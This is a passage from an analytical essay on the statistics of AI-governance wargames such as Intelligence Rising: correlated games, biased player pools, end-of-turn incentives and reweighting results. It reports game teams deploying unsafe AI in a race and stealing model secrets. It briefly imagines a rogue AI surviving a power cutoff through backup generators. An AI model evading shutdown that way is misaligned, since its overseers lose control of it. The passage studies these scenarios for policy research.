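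The 7% upper bound for Intelligence Rising is too low because its games weren't independent. The three facilitators had designed the game together, regularly exchanged experiences, and were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. If one of them tended to describe waiting as pointless, that would have affected every game they ran. Nobody has measured the correlation *ρ* between games run by the same facilitator. If it is only 0.1, the correction used for teammates reduces the 43 games to the equivalent of about 18 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 15%. If the facilitator completely determined the outcome, there would be only three independent observations and the bound would be 63%.

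Even a low bound applies only to players from the same pool under the same rules. It accounts for luck, but not for bias in how the players were chosen.

### Why did no team delay?

In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns. The teams can't simply have overlooked the option, because the facilitators offered it in almost all the games. A few games lacked that offer, so there were fewer than 43 clear opportunities to delay. With 35, for example, the upper bound on the rate of delay would be 8% even if the games were independent.

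The players' familiarity with AI safety arguably strengthens the finding. If people who worry about unsafe AI won't wait, executives who worry less surely won't either. In the bias formula, the careful type has a rate of about zero, and the less careful type can't go below zero. The skew would then cause little error and, if anything, make companies look too cautious.

This argument assumes that players bring their own caution to the role, but they were asked to act as the company's leaders would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players generally portrayed AI companies as more irresponsible than either the American or the Chinese government, especially near the end. People who work on AI risk may well have a low opinion of the companies that build AI. If that opinion shaped how they played, the skew would work the other way, because the most worried players would portray the most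 reckless executives. The finding would then be evidence of the players' beliefs, like their stereotypes of China.

Four of the games provide some evidence against this explanation. They were for AI companies, whose staff presumably think better of the industry than its critics do, and no team in them delayed for safety either. However, even if all four games reached the decision, the upper bound on the rate of delay is still 53%. Employees may also think highly of their own company and still play a rival as reckless.

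In some games, players also paused AI development before anyone had reached AGI. This frequently led to a better outcome, though the facilitators consider such caution perhaps less realistic. In almost every game, at least one actor championed AI safety. If players had merely been cynical about everyone, they would probably have paused development and championed safety less often. They seem to behave differently at the end of the game.

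The rules could explain that change. The online version of the game gives each team its own conditions for winning, and several teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn. A team that waits then has no later turn in which to benefit, and its rival may deploy anyway. Dice determine whether the AI is safe, and a bad roll has no consequences for the players outside the game. So a team might well deploy the AI regardless of what its members think of AI companies.

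The rules probably explain more of the result than the choice of players does, since the same kinds of players sometimes paused when there was still time left. The finding is therefore decent evidence that caring about safety isn't enough to make a team stop at the end of a close race, but much weaker evidence about how often a real company would wait, because a company has to live with the consequences.

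A survey of how much players trust AI companies couldn't settle the matter by itself, because every team made the same choice and there is no difference in behaviour for trust to explain. The organiser first needs a finer measure, such as the highest chance of catastrophe at which a player would still deploy. Each player could privately write down this figure for their character and for themselves. If a player would personally accept a 1% chance but has the chief executive accept 20%, the player is acting out an opinion of the company. If the two figures are about the same, the argument that the skew strengthens the finding is more credible. Continuing the game for two turns after deployment would show whether teams hurried because the game was about to end.

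For some other findings, the direction of the skew is easier to guess. The facilitators report that elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican usually disrupted trust and international agreements and tended to end badly for the world, though the size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president. They don't report the players' politics, but a pool of young, highly educated people, most of them in Europe, probably contains few Republicans. People are likely to portray a president they dislike as more erratic, so the skew probably exaggerates this result, and a pool of former Republican officials might have produced the opposite one.

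The frequent theft of AI secrets is more likely to recur with other players, because it happened with groups as different as students and insurers, and real intelligence agencies are hardly more reluctant to steal than students. But theft is less risky in a game, because nobody goes to prison when a spy is caught.

### The defence of exploratory games

Designers of exploratory games can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that they want to learn what could happen, not how often it would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game that is also useful for exploring plausible futures, because players can attempt almost anything. A biologist can show that a new species of beetle exists without taking a random sample of the forest. Similarly, one run is enough to show that a group of people can arrive at a certain plan or mistake.

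The defence protects some kinds of claim and not others.

| Claim after a series of games | Does the defence protect it? |
|---|---|
| A team lost its lead when a rival stole its model on the last turn | Yes, since one case is enough |
| Governments can sign a treaty and still secretly break it | Yes, if the cheating would also be feasible outside the game |
| Companies usually neglect safety near the end | No, because other players might do so less often |
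| Companies would never delay for safety | No, because the players who would delay may be missing |
| These are the main dangers of an AI race | No, because other players might have found different ones |

Many of the published findings from Intelligence Rising are about how often something happens, such as "in most games" or "almost always", and the facilitators base advice to governments on these patterns. A reader can accept that an agreement may collapse in the way they describe without accepting that most agreements would.

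Possibilities that come up in a game also need to be checked outside it. If a team shuts down a rogue AI by cutting off its electricity, the plan worked because the facilitator allowed it to. An engineer still has to check whether the data centre has its own generators, which could keep the AI running.

The defence also creates a problem for games with similar players, because a search for possibilities depends on variety. Suppose only one group in 500 from the usual pool would think of a particular danger to the banking system. The chance that it comes up at least once in 43 games is about 8%. If half of all groups of bank supervisors would think of it, the chance that it comes up at least once in two games with such groups is 75%. An exploratory game therefore needs some bank supervisors, even if their proportion isn't representative.

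Players of Intelligence Rising frequently objected to a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to take control. They may have had good economic reasons, but the facilitators think the players may also have struggled to imagine such an unfamiliar outcome. The facilitators mention the East India Company as a precedent. A historian of the British Empire might have tried to work out how it could happen again.

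### Widening the pool

The bias formula can help organisers decide whom to recruit next. The most valuable recruits are people of types that are common in the target population, rare in the pool and likely to behave differently from current players. For Intelligence Rising, these probably include people who have run large companies, and officials from outside Europe and North America. Another dozen students of AI governance would add very little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run AI role-plays in other parts of the world and compare what they learn.

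Organisers should report the new games separately. Suppose the old pool of players pauses in 52% of 43 games and the new pool in about 28% of ten. The combined figure is 47%, which describes neither pool. The separate figures at least suggest that the choice of players matters, though with only ten new games the difference could be luck.

Outside facilitators would help too. The Intelligence Rising team has been adding facilitators since 2023, but existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks, so the new ones may share many of their assumptions. Someone who had no part in designing the game is more likely to question its usual rulings. Each facilitator should also run games for several kinds of group. If one person runs every game in Singapore and another runs every game in Cambridge, nobody can separate the facilitator's influence from the players'.

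When new players are unavailable, an organiser can reweight the old results by each player type's share of the target population. Suppose that population is 20% type A and 80% type B, but in 50 games type A players made the decision 40 times and paused in 24, while type B players made it 10 times and paused in 2. The raw pause rate is 52%, and reweighting gives the correct rate of 28%. But this estimate depends mostly on the ten type B games. If one more type B player had paused, it would have been 36%. The reweighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 15 games with a representative group of players.

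Pollsters routinely reweight their samples, but they have much more data. For its Public Record survey, Anthropic questioned 51,993 Americans and weighted the answers to match US Census figures. Even so, only 232 respondents were in Alaska, and the margins of error for individual states reached 9.1 percentage points. There is no census of the people who might run an AI company or a government during an AI crisis, so a wargame organiser has to guess the target shares, and it is sensible to try several guesses. In the example, if type A makes up anything from 10% to 40% of the target population, the estimate stays between 24% and 36%.

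Reweighting can't make up for a type of person who never played. If such people make up 30% of the target population, the share of them who would make a given choice could be anything from 0% to 100%, which leaves the estimate for the whole population uncertain by 30 points, even before accounting for chance. Evidence from opinion polling is discouraging for organisers who want a language model to play the missing people. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that AI "digital twins" of survey respondents estimated the American public's mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. An organiser who used a model to play missing Republicans might therefore be relying on it where it is least accurate.

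People who accept an invitation can also differ from others of the same type. A Treasury official who gives up an afternoon for an AI wargame probably takes AI more seriously than colleagues who declined. Giving that official's decisions four times the weight would not correct for this difference. The organiser could email everyone who declined a couple of questions, such as when they expect AGI and whether they would support a pause, and compare their answers with those the players gave before the game.
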